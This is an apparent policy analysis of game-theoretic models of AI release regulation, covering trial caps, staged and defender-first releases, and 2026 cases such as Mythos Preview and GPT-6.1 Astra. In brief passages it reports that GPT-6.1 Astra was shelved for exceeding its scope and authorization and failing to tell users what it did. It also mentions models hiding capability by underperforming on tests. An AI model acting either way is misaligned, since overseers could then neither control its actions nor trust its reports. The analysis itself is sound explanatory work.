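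At the start nobody knows how harmful the AI model is. The developer and the regulator have different opinions about it, and the regulator can't observe the developer's. Leaving aside any harm that users do to themselves, let $u$ be what the model is worth to each user, all of which the developer can charge, and let $h$ be the harm that one person's use does to each household. An unregulated developer releases the model to everyone if

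$$u \ge \chi\,E_D[h],$$

where $E_D$ is the developer's expectation and $\chi$ is 1 if the developer suffers as much as one household, or 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. By the regulator's own expectation $E_R$, immediate release benefits society only if

$$u \ge (N+\chi)\,E_R[h].$$

The developer ignores the harm to the $N$ households, so it releases some models that do more harm than good.

A tax equal to the actual harm, collected after the harm occurs, leads the developer to release a model only when the regulator would want it released, if the two sides agree about the risk. Suppose they disagree about a model worth $10 to each user. The regulator expects each user to cause $12 of harm in total, and the developer expects $6. The developer releases the model because it foresees a profit of $4 per user after tax, while the regulator foresees a loss to society of $2 per user. Even when the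 two sides agree, the tax can fail under limited liability, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its means.

The regulator could instead charge its own estimate of $12 in advance. That would stop the release, but a tax of this kind still gets the trial wrong. In the game, a trial on $m$ users has a chance $(m/k)^a$ of producing information, where $k$ is the number of users that guarantees it and $a$ is between 0 and 1. The best trial size, up to a maximum of $k$, is

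$$m^* = k\left(\frac{a\Lambda N}{k}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the expected later gain from knowing the trial's results, divided by the expected net harm of giving one more person access now. A developer that thinks good results are more likely than the regulator thinks they are has a higher $\Lambda$. With a million households, $k = 10{,}000$ and $a = 0.5$, a regulator whose $\Lambda$ is 0.01 wants 2,500 trial users, while a developer whose $\Lambda$ is twice as high, at 0.02, wants four times as many, or 10,000.

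To correct for this, the tax would have to depend on the developer's beliefs. The regulator couldn't learn them by asking, because a developer could lower its tax by claiming to be pessimistic. It could only set a single rate that balanced the errors of all the developers it might face.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule does better. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator caps the trial at the size it considers best, 2,500 users in the example. After the results arrive, it either permits full release or orders the model's withdrawal. Every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants a trial of at least that size, so each runs a trial of exactly that size, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, proposed this rule more than a year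 before Executive Order 14409.

The result depends on developers never being more pessimistic than the regulator, because a cap can stop a developer from testing on too many people but can't make a very pessimistic one test on enough. The regulator must also know, among other things, what the AI model is worth to its users and how informative a trial of a given size would be.

The developer's incentives also depend on what happens by default. In this game, the regulator blocks the release of a risky model if its trial produces no information, so the developer has a strong reason to want an informative trial. Under the executive order, a developer that declines the voluntary process may release its model anyway, unless the government finds some other legal power to stop it. The US arrangement therefore has something like the game's trial but lacks the default refusal that makes developers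 want one.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 as an example of a developer running such a trial voluntarily. In their game, however, an unregulated developer does this only if it expects its own losses from each user to exceed what that user would pay. Damage to its reputation might be that large. Fear of regulation could also lead a developer to run a trial, but the game's unregulated case doesn't include it.

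If a release can't be reversed, the regulator's best policy in the game is to permit or forbid it at the outset. This probably applies to open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

### A rule on one firm changes what another does

Many AI products are made by two companies. One trains a general-purpose AI model, and the other adapts it for particular users, such as hospitals or law firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) calls these companies the generalist and the specialist, and shows that a weak safety rule on the specialist can make the final product less safe.

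In this game, the regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The generalist then invests in safety and performance. The specialist sees the result and may add to both but can't reduce either. Each company knows the rule and the other's costs. If either refuses to take part, both earn nothing. Otherwise they share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance.

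In the paper's simplest case, revenue equals safety plus performance, each company receives half of it, and each pays a cost equal to the square of what it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product therefore reaches the market with a safety level of 0.50, and performance reaches 0.50 in the same way.

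Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.40, which is less than the 0.50 the product would have without regulation. If the generalist does no safety work, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.40, and the generalist earns half of that, or 0.20, from safety at no cost. If the generalist contributes as before, it earns half of 0.50, or 0.25, less a cost of 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875. So the generalist stops contributing, and the specialist does just enough to comply.

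| Rule | Generalist's safety work | Final safety | Generalist's total payoff | Specialist's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Specialist must deliver 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.3875 | 0.2275 |
| Generalist must deliver 0.30, specialist 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.3975 | 0.3975 |

In this example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the generalist still earns more by contributing. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one above 0.50 raises it. Above 0.75, the specialist would quit unless the generalist did more of the work.

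Laufer and colleagues prove that this backfiring is not peculiar to these numbers. Let $c_{pp}$ and $c_{ss}$ measure how steeply a company's costs rise with performance and safety, and let $c_{ps}$ measure how much work on one raises the cost of the other. Let $r_p$ and $r_s$ be what the market pays for each. If costs are quadratic, both companies receive part of the revenue, and for both of them

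$$c_{ps} < \min\left(\sqrt{c_{pp}c_{ss}},\ \frac{c_{pp}r_s}{r_p},\ \frac{c_{ss}r_p}{r_s}\right),$$

then some minimum imposed on the specialist alone, slightly below the level of safety the product would have reached without regulation, makes it less safe. In plain terms, the condition ensures that both companies would have invested in both safety and performance anyway. If the market would have produced no safety at all, there would be none for a weak rule to destroy. A minimum on the generalist alone never backfires, but minimums on both companies can if they are badly chosen.

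The last row of the table shows a well-chosen rule. Both companies earn more than they would without regulation, even though the rule only removes options. Each would like the other to do more safety work, but neither can trust the other's promise to do it, since the specialist would gain by doing less once the generalist had invested. A rule that binds both companies makes such promises credible. The proof that both benefit requires a slightly stricter condition, which also limits how much safety work may reduce the cost of performance work.

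The backfiring result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the specialist can do whatever safety work the generalist leaves undone. A hospital-software company might be able to correct misleading medical advice, but it could hardly remove an ability to break into networks that the original developer had trained into the model. The second is that the regulator announces its rule and never changes it. A regulator that saw safety fall from 0.50 to 0.40 could raise the minimum, and a generalist that expected this would have less to gain from doing nothing.

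### Why rivals release early

Pre-emption means acting early to stop a rival from acting first. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies this idea to AI developers. It is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and its author labels it "preliminary and incomplete". The paper deserves attention because its subject is release dates, but several of its claims don't follow from its own equations.

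Two identical developers start work at the same moment, and each chooses when to release. An AI model's quality, $q(t)$, rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each developer knows exactly how good the other's model is, because quality depends on nothing except time. Whoever releases first gets a share $f$ of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets the rest. In Qi's main example, a developer that releases at time $t$ earns

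$$e^{-rt}\,q(t) \times \text{market share}, \qquad q(t) = 1 - e^{-t},$$

where $r$ is the rate at which future income loses value.

With $r = 0.1$, a developer without rivals would release at time 2.40, when quality has reached 0.91 of its maximum. If two competing developers both planned to wait that long, either could win 70% of the market instead of half (taking $f = 0.7$) by releasing a moment earlier. The other would then want to go earlier still. This continues back to the time $t^*$ at which leading is worth no more than letting the rival lead:

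$$f\,e^{-rt^*}q(t^*) = (1-f)\max_{t>t^*} e^{-rt}q(t).$$

In the example, the first release comes at $t^*$ = 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. Qi calculates that a release at 2.64 would be best for society. Adding a third developer would bring the first release forward to about 0.17, because the followers would split the remaining 30%, making it less attractive to be one. Qi infers that concentrating AI development in fewer companies would make releases safer.

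These results depend on the first developer keeping 70% of the market even after a much better model appears. Qi's own evidence casts doubt on that. Qi reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini surpassed ChatGPT on important benchmarks. If release order alone determined market share, OpenAI would have had no reason to worry. Qi also assumes that a better AI model always does less harm. That may be true when the harm comes from a chatbot's wrong answers, but a model that gets better at breaking into networks becomes more dangerous, so an early, weaker release might be safer.

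Qi predicts that both developers will release at $t^*$ and that release dates will therefore cluster, but the payoffs imply that one developer should lead and the other should follow much later. If both release at 0.38, they split the market equally and each earns about 0.15. A developer that lets its rival release first and waits until 2.40 earns about 0.21, with a smaller share but a far better product. Release dates would cluster if the government set a strict minimum quality, because both developers would then release as soon as they met it.

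As evidence of clustering, Qi cites the new models that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released between November 12 and 24, 2025. These releases were strikingly close together, but similar training schedules could also explain the timing. Another of the paper's examples is hardly a cluster, because its releases were spread over a year: GPT-4 in March 2023, Gemini in December 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024.

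An extension of the game lets a developer release to part of the market, learn about the risks, and then widen access or stop. Qi predicts that developers will start with narrower releases when the possible harm is more uncertain. A developer with a very good AI model may also stage its release for strategic reasons, first describing the model in a research paper and selling it later, to show that it can tolerate the delay. Qi expects the stages to become fewer and shorter as the advantage of being first grows, because rivals could take customers who are kept waiting. These predictions are plausible, but the paper only sketches a proof. They also concern only the developer's own incentives, whereas other models cover who else gains when access is delayed.

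Qi concludes that a compulsory waiting period makes AI less safe, but this does not follow from the game. Suppose each developer must announce that its model is finished, stop improving it, and wait for a period $\Delta$ before release. Qi argues that developers will announce earlier by $\Delta$ and so release a worse model on the same date. However, the wait reduces the value of leading and the value of following by the same factor, $e^{-r\Delta}$, so it does not affect the comparison between them. The developers should still announce at 0.38 and release the same model later. Qi's argument therefore gives no reason to oppose a 30-day review, although a review might still have drawbacks that the game leaves out.

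### The Poisoned Apple effect

Releasing a model can also be a way to change the rules. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* calls a release a "Poisoned Apple" if the regulator changes the rules, one player gains while the other loses, and neither has any use for the new model under the new rules. The release of the fifth language model in the paper's example of Alice and Bob meets these conditions.

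Alice and Bob are dividing a sum of money that shrinks as they delay, and each chooses a language model to bargain for them. The regulator wants the fairest split and can work out what they would choose under every set of rules. Before the release, neither side's bargaining agent has information about how costly delay is for the other side. Alice's payoff is 0.49 and Bob's is 0.50.

Then the fifth model becomes available. Under the old rules, Alice would use it, raising her payoff to 0.51 and cutting Bob's to 0.40. To restore fairness, the regulator makes each side's cost of delay known to the other. Alice and Bob both respond by switching to models that were already available, which gives Alice 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Bob does better than he would have under the old rules but worse than before the release, while the release has raised Alice's payoff by 0.03 even though she doesn't use the new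 model.

The payoffs come from about 80,000 simulated games of bargaining, trade and persuasion among 13 language models. The same research group had collected this data to evaluate how language models behave in such games, not to demonstrate the effect. Up to about three in ten of the releases that helped one player and hurt the other were Poisoned Apples.

Giving the regulator the power to ban one language model makes things worse. In bargaining games with a regulator that wants fairness, the share rises from 25.0% to 40.6%. The regulator can sometimes achieve a fairer result by banning a different model and changing the rules than by simply banning the new one. Because it has more options both before and after a release, its best choice is more likely to change when the model is released. The share eventually falls if the regulator can ban many models.

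The Poisoned Apple effect requires a regulator that recalculates after every release and changes the rules for small gains. In the example, switching improves fairness from 0.976 to 0.990. If political obstacles kept the regulator from acting on so small a difference, it would avoid being manipulated, but Bob would be left with 0.40.

"Manipulation" is also too strong a word for what the calculations show. They add each language model to the available set in turn and record who gains, but no player in the game decides whether to release one. In practice, a developer would need to know who would gain, predict the regulator's response, and find the benefit worth the cost of building the model. The rules in the game also govern how AI agents bargain, not whether an AI model is safe enough to release, so the game is only an analogy for safety regulation. In the analogous case, a developer might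 release a model that prompts a new testing requirement and profit because its rivals find the tests harder to pass, even if hardly anyone uses that model.

### Which regulators react

The four games differ most in whether the regulator can respond to anything that happens after its first move.

| Game | When the regulator chooses the rule | What developers choose | Assumption that carries the result |
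|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Before the trial and again after its results | Size of the trial; release or withdrawal | No developer is more pessimistic than the regulator |
| Laufer and colleagues | Once, before anyone invests | Investment in safety and performance | The specialist can supply the safety work that the generalist omits |
| Qi | Once, before development ends | Release date | The first to release keeps most of the market |
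| *Sequential LLM Release* | Again after every release | Nothing; new models simply appear | The regulator changes the rules even for small gains |

Only *Sequential LLM Release* has a regulator that reacts to new capability itself, changing its choice when a new AI model becomes available. The regulator in the trial game reacts to evidence about the harm done by one AI model, whose abilities stay the same. Qi, like Laufer and colleagues, fixes the rule in advance, which suits a statute that Congress is unlikely to revisit for years. This suits the US executive branch in 2026 less well, since the administration went from issuing an executive order to restricting a particular model in ten days.

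The trial game comes closest to a full feedback loop. The developer chooses how many people to include, the results inform the regulator, and the regulator decides whether the product can continue. A full loop would need at least one more round, in which the developer of the next AI model has learned from how the regulator treated this one. None of the games has that round, so none can show whether strict rules make releases more cautious or more secretive over time.

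Players in these games also cannot hide a model's true capability by underperforming on a test or withholding a result. Trial results are public, the specialist sees exactly what the generalist has done, and Qi's developers know the quality of each other's models. Economists have a separate body of work, disclosure theory, on when companies reveal unfavorable information about themselves, but none of these games uses it.

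None of these games gives a developer a reason to keep an AI model for itself, either. Withdrawn models earn nothing in the trial game, and Qi's developers earn nothing before release. Real developers can use an unreleased model to write code and do research. Adding that benefit to the trial game would reduce what the developer loses from refusal, and so weaken its reason to take part in the trial. In Qi's game, the benefit would make waiting more attractive and could reverse the prediction that competition brings releases forward. The direction of competition's effect would depend on whether early access to the market or early access to the model was worth more, and these games don't show which.

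## Staged release

In Qi's game, a developer that cared only about its own profit could release an AI model to part of the market before widening access. Developers usually defend this practice by saying that the wait benefits other people. Whether other people benefit depends on who gets the model first, how quickly they act, and who else can obtain something equivalent in the meantime.

### What makes a release staged

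A release is staged only if some outside group gets the AI model before others, access later widens, and the later groups receive substantially the same model. If no outsider has the model until a single launch day, the developer has delayed the release. If banks get a version with fewer restrictions than students do, and both keep their versions, the developer has segmented its market. If no outsider ever gets the model, the developer has withheld it.

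Outsiders often can't tell at the start whether a limited release is staged or permanently restricted. If only twenty companies have a model, other customers may get it in a month or never. A developer's promise to widen access is some evidence that the release is staged, but outsiders can't be sure until access widens. Developers can also combine the two approaches, for example by opening a model to the public after a month while reserving its most dangerous functions for vetted users.

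Staged release dates from 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, an AI model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so in February it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and gave selected research partners early access to the largest version. The public could download the largest version in November, 264 days after the announcement (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Two computer science graduates had already published a replica of it in August.

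The purpose of staging has changed since then. In 2019, OpenAI used the months between releases to watch for misuse of the smaller versions and to let researchers study the larger ones. In 2026, the companies that get a model first are mainly supposed to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers can use it to exploit them. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 as a file that nobody could take back, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their best models on servers, where they can monitor users and withdraw access.

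### The contest in "The Oracle's Gambit"

Software companies have long relied on head starts of this kind. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the vendor privately and waits, typically for 90 days, before publishing it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) argues that AI is undermining this arrangement. The wait protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw on their own, and if users can install the published patch before attackers turn it into an attack. AI models now help attackers find flaws cheaply, and the time from patch to attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. An AI developer could restore the head start by giving defenders its new model first.

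The game has three players: an AI developer, a defender who maintains software, and an attacker. The developer moves first by committing to a window of $W$ weeks. The defender gets the new AI model immediately, while the attacker must use the previous one until the window closes. If $W$ is zero, both get the new model immediately. The developer may also withhold it from both for all 48 weeks of the game.

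The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw. The defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it. Another 11% of users then install the patch each week. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its AI model determines the chance of success. Once an exploit works, the attacker can use it every week, doing damage in proportion to the share of users who lack the patch.

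The developer foresees all this and picks the window that maximizes

$$U(W) = u(W) - cW.$$

Here $u(W)$ is the defender's welfare, which falls as expected damage and the cost of the defender's work rise, and $c$ is the developer's loss for each week it delays releasing the model to the wider market.

Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities rather than on the level they share. Their estimated success rates help explain why. A step that succeeds with probability $\kappa$ each week takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average, so the average time each side needs for a single flaw is the sum of these times over its steps. The table excludes attacks that start from a shipped patch.

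| AI model in use | Weeks until the exploit works | Weeks until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on both sides | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini on both sides | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview on both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Mythos Preview for the defender, Opus 4.6 for the attacker | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Moving both sides from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview makes both faster but lengthens the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone puts the patch 1.5 weeks ahead. The full game shows the same pattern. As both sides advance from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely improves, from −13.79 to −13.22, where −1 is the damage from one fully exposed flaw in one week. When only the defender has Mythos Preview,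 welfare improves to −9.47 and attack frequency drops to 0.26.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps. The first two rows of the table don't fit that explanation, because the defender had just as many steps when both sides used GPT-4o and still shipped the patch first on average. Later models improved more at attacking than at defending. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing a working exploit rises from 0.14 to 0.26, but the chance of writing a patch only from 0.24 to 0.31. The outcome therefore depends on how well a shared model attacks compared with how well it defends, as well as on the gap between the two sides. A model that was much better at testing patches might help defenders even if everybody had it.

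### Inputs that nobody measured

The success rates are the weakest part of the game because they came from an AI model rather than from observation. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They gave each persona benchmark results and the developers' own documentation, had it estimate how likely each step was to succeed in a week, and used the average estimates as the success rates.

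Landolt and colleagues tested how much the inputs mattered by varying them by as much as the personas disagreed about them. Some form of staged release remained the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the variations, depending on the AI model. But five personas of a single AI model probably share its mistakes, so the real uncertainty could be much larger than their disagreements suggest. A benchmark score is also poor evidence of how often a team of busy maintainers finishes a patch in a given week.

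In Landolt and colleagues' game, the best window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks when there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks when there are two. Because a second flaw doubles the window, neither figure can serve as a timetable, and Landolt and colleagues say that the game identifies a strategy rather than a precise duration. They also had no public data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value that makes the best window intermediate in length.

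The game describes developers' actual behavior poorly. It recommends a staged release for all four steps from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Its longest typical window, 25 weeks, is for o4-mini, which is far less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview. But OpenAI released o4-mini to ChatGPT subscribers on launch day, and Anthropic made Opus 4.5 and 4.6 generally available. The developer in the game weighs harm to the defender as heavily as its own losses, which real companies have little reason to do. This is less of a problem if the game is meant as advice.

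### When attackers have another source

"The Oracle's Gambit" assumes that the attacker cannot get the new capability anywhere else before the window closes. Commey's paper drops this assumption. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, may steal the model, train an imitation on its answers, or use a foreign equivalent. Many ordinary defenders can do none of these things, so restricting a model may delay them longer than it delays the attackers it was meant to stop.

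Suppose sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate of $\lambda_S$ per year, and defenders outside the first stage do so at a rate of $\lambda_D$. A group with rate $\lambda$ has a probability of $e^{-\lambda t}$ of still having no substitute after $t$ years, so an immediate release would add that much to its chance of having the capability by then. In Commey's illustrative baseline, $\lambda_S$ is 0.95 and $\lambda_D$ is 0.70. After one year, an immediate release would have added 39 percentage points to the sophisticated attackers' chance of having the capability and 50 to the defenders'.

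Opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, would gain nearly 100 points from release because they had no substitute. The value of restricting release therefore depends on whether opportunistic or professional attackers would do more of the harm.

A defender-first window succeeds in Commey's model if the chosen partners have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. The probability of this is

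$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the length of the window in years and $\mu$ is the rate at which partners turn access into working protection. Commey's baseline sets $\mu$ at 2.5, an average of about five months. A 30-day window then succeeds 18% of the time, a 168-day window succeeds 58% of the time, and no window does better than 72%.

If attackers needed only four months on average to find a substitute, success would fall to 42% for the 168-day window but only to 17% for the 30-day one. A short window fails mostly because partners are slow, regardless of how fast attackers are. Commey therefore advises developers to end a window when milestones are met, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of on a set date.

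Open-weight models are the most visible substitutes. In July 2026, according to figures Commey takes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the leading ones performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's evaluations from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The window for Mythos Preview was 168 days, or about five and a half months, so by the newer estimate an attacker with an open-weight model might catch up before the window closed.

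That comparison is rough. The estimate covers only hacking, and for longer attacks it relies on a handful of simulated networks. It also measures the time between releases rather than how long an attacker needs to obtain and use a substitute. A thief could have the original model within days, while a small criminal group might be unable to run an open-weight equivalent. The Chinese company Moonshot published the parameters of its Kimi K3 model in July, but recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run it. Cost is less of an obstacle for some other models. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

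Nobody has measured $\lambda_S$, $\lambda_D$ or $\mu$, and Commey does not claim to know which policy is best. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release of open weights with safeguards performed best in 43.6%, a defender-first window in 31.3%, and permanently controlled access in 18.3%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access performed best in 32.3% of combinations with wider ranges, but in only 7.7% with narrower ones.

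The calculations also apply to a window that ends when the model's parameters become downloadable. If the last stage is instead a service that the developer can monitor and shut off, widening access helps attackers less and is easier to reverse. Such control can also hinder defenders. After the July intrusion, commercial AI services refused to analyze records of the attack for Hugging Face, so its staff ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines.

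### Mythos Preview: Anthropic's choice

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, who got early access through Project Glasswing to look for software flaws. AISI found that it was the first AI model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that one well-staffed partner used its head start, but it does not show how many attacks the fixes prevented or whether less capable partners did as well.

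Regulation explains little about this decision, which came two months before Executive Order 14409. The influence seems to have run mainly from the decision to regulation. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "got everyone really worried" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

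The timing rules out the order as a cause, but Anthropic may still have hoped to avoid or influence future rules by showing restraint. It may also have had commercial reasons. Commey points out that a developer can earn more from restricted access whether or not the restriction makes anybody safer.

Mythos Preview also does not quite fit the definition of a staged release. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general users and pitched it as a safer version of Mythos, so access widened partly through a different product, which is closer to segmentation.

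### GPT-5.6 Sol: the government's request

The government's influence is much clearer with GPT-5.6 Sol. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials had asked the company to begin with a short list of partners and would approve access "customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces the request to conversations with two White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy. Stan calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

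OpenAI opened the preview two days later to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the limited start to the government's request. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the defenders who need them. The company said it was cooperating because this seemed the surest way to release the model more broadly within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

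In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was phasing the release because of a large increase in capability and uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools, even though Sol had not crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete, working attack by itself.

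OpenAI might therefore have staged the release to some extent without the government's request. The government added the approval of individual customers and probably made the first group smaller. Nobody outside the company knows how many customers OpenAI would otherwise have started with, or how long it would have limited access to them.

Government pressure explains much of what happened to Sol, although no law required any of it and the executive order's voluntary framework was still unfinished. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had in effect banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so OpenAI had reason to think that refusing a voluntary request could have serious consequences. Representative Trahan objected that officials were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight."

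### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved after tests

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that on October 26 OpenAI launched Terra, a cheaper and less capable model from the same generation as GPT-6.1 Astra, in its workplace and coding products and for outside developers. It is unclear whether any outside partner received GPT-6.1 Astra that month. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. On this evidence, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and delayed the next improvement to its best product line by several weeks. Neither is a staged release, because no first group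 is known to have received the model.

The executive order is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's decision. The order defines a covered model by its ability to hack, whereas OpenAI's complaint was that a model exceeded its instructions, which could happen in any kind of work. A broader fear of regulation is more plausible, because senators were then discussing a power to block unsafe models, and another incident like the July intrusion would have strengthened their case. But such an incident would also have alarmed customers and investors, and OpenAI had its own reasons not to sell a product that ignored its limits. OpenAI's stated reason is specific and enough to explain the decision, though its internal records might show that regulation played a part.

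### Where the review clock starts

The review under Executive Order 14409 is scheduled by counting back from the release to trusted partners rather than from the public release. This affects whether a developer wants a partner stage.

The table shows the earliest date the public could get an AI model if the developer finishes it on September 1, the government uses its full 30 days, and any partner stage lasts another 30.

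| When the review takes place | Without a partner stage | With a partner stage | Delay from adding the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | September 1 | October 1 | 30 days |
| Before public release | October 1 | October 1 | None |
| Before release to partners | October 1, or September 1 if no review applies | October 31 | 30 or 60 days |

Under the order, partners have to wait until the government's review ends. The order doesn't specify how the review applies to a developer that skips partners. If officials still expect a 30-day review before public release, the partner stage adds a month. If they consider the review inapplicable, skipping the stage saves two months. Either way, a developer in a hurry has less reason to offer early access than it would if the review only had to come before public release. Partners could then test the model at the same time as the government, and the partner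 stage would add no time.

A developer can reduce this effect. The order covers models still in development, so the review can overlap with the company's own final tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI innovation and security executive order* (2026) says the order's assessments may build on CAISI's evaluations, so the review may overlap with those too. The developer can also make the partner stage very short. If officials would otherwise delay the launch, a partner stage may be the quickest way to reach any customers, which is roughly how OpenAI justified the preview of Sol.

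Mythos Preview came too early to test the argument. Sol had a partner stage even though the order was 24 days old, but the government had asked for that stage. The case therefore shows only that a direct request can outweigh the incentive.

OpenAI's later releases are more informative. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got the model on September 3, a month after the framework was due. Business customers and subscribers to the expensive Pro plans began getting it a day later, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had no early stage. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, describes a simultaneous launch in OpenAI's workplace product, coding tool and developer interface.

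OpenAI's partner stage thus shrank from a planned few weeks to one day and was then dropped, as the argument about the clock would predict. But OpenAI had opposed this kind of access from the start. Qi's game also predicts shorter stages whenever rivals can take waiting customers, and the November launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. It is not public whether the government classed either Astra model as covered, or when it first had access to them. Without that information, the clock's effect can't be separated from the effects of OpenAI's preferences and the competition it faced.

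The shrinking release stages count against the idea that more dangerous models get longer ones. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at the Critical level for hacking, which Sol had not reached, but gave defenders no early access, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. Instead, OpenAI's safeguards block certain high-risk requests from ordinary users, and the company plans to support approved defensive research through a program called Daybreak. These differences in access began on launch day, and OpenAI has not announced when they will end.

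## Segmentation by customer, country and legal threshold

OpenAI's plan to give ordinary users and approved security researchers different access to GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of segmentation. Such differences may be permanent, unlike the stages of a release.

### How developers divide a market

A developer can choose its customers, for example by vetting security firms and turning everyone else away. It can run one model with different safeguards for different customers, so that a power company can use it to look for software flaws but a student can't. It can launch a product in the United States but not in the European Union (EU). Or it can publish the weights, or trained parameters, of one model while keeping a stronger one on its own servers. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it published its gpt-oss models two days before launching GPT-5 as a service.

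These barriers differ in strength. A developer can quickly tighten the safeguards on its own servers, but it can't change those on a copy that someone has downloaded. A license may forbid Europeans to use published weights, but it can't prevent the file from reaching Europe.

A company facing a strict rule in one region can sell a compliant product everywhere, build a special version for that region, or stay out. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts the cost of making separate versions and the ability to leave the market among the factors that determine whether EU rules will shape AI products sold elsewhere. If a special version is cheap, the rule changes little outside the region, but if it is expensive, the company's choice depends on how much it would lose by leaving.

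### Two motives for the same product line

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices according to what they are willing to pay. A seller that doesn't know what each customer would pay can offer two versions and let customers choose, and the cheaper version may be the better one with a feature disabled. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes how Intel made its 486SX chip by disabling part of the more expensive 486DX.

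Suppose ten security firms would each pay $100 for an unrestricted AI model and $40 for a version that refuses hacking requests. A hundred ordinary customers would each pay $30 for either version. Serving an extra customer costs nothing. The table shows the most the developer can earn.

| Who may buy the unrestricted version | Developer sells only that version | Developer sells both versions |
|---|---|---|
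| Anyone | $3,300 | $3,900 |
| Only vetted security firms | $1,000 | $3,900 |

If the developer sells only an unrestricted version, it does best by charging everybody $30. If it also sells a restricted version, it charges $30 for that and $90 for the unrestricted one. It can't charge the full $100 that the unrestricted version is worth to a security firm, because the firm would then prefer to pay $30 for the restricted version, which it values at $40.

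If anyone may buy the unrestricted model, the second version adds $600 through price discrimination. If a regulator confines the unrestricted model to vetted firms, the second version adds $2,900, because the developer could not otherwise sell to ordinary customers. The developer sells the same two products at the same prices in both cases, so outsiders can't infer its motive from its product line alone.

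### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

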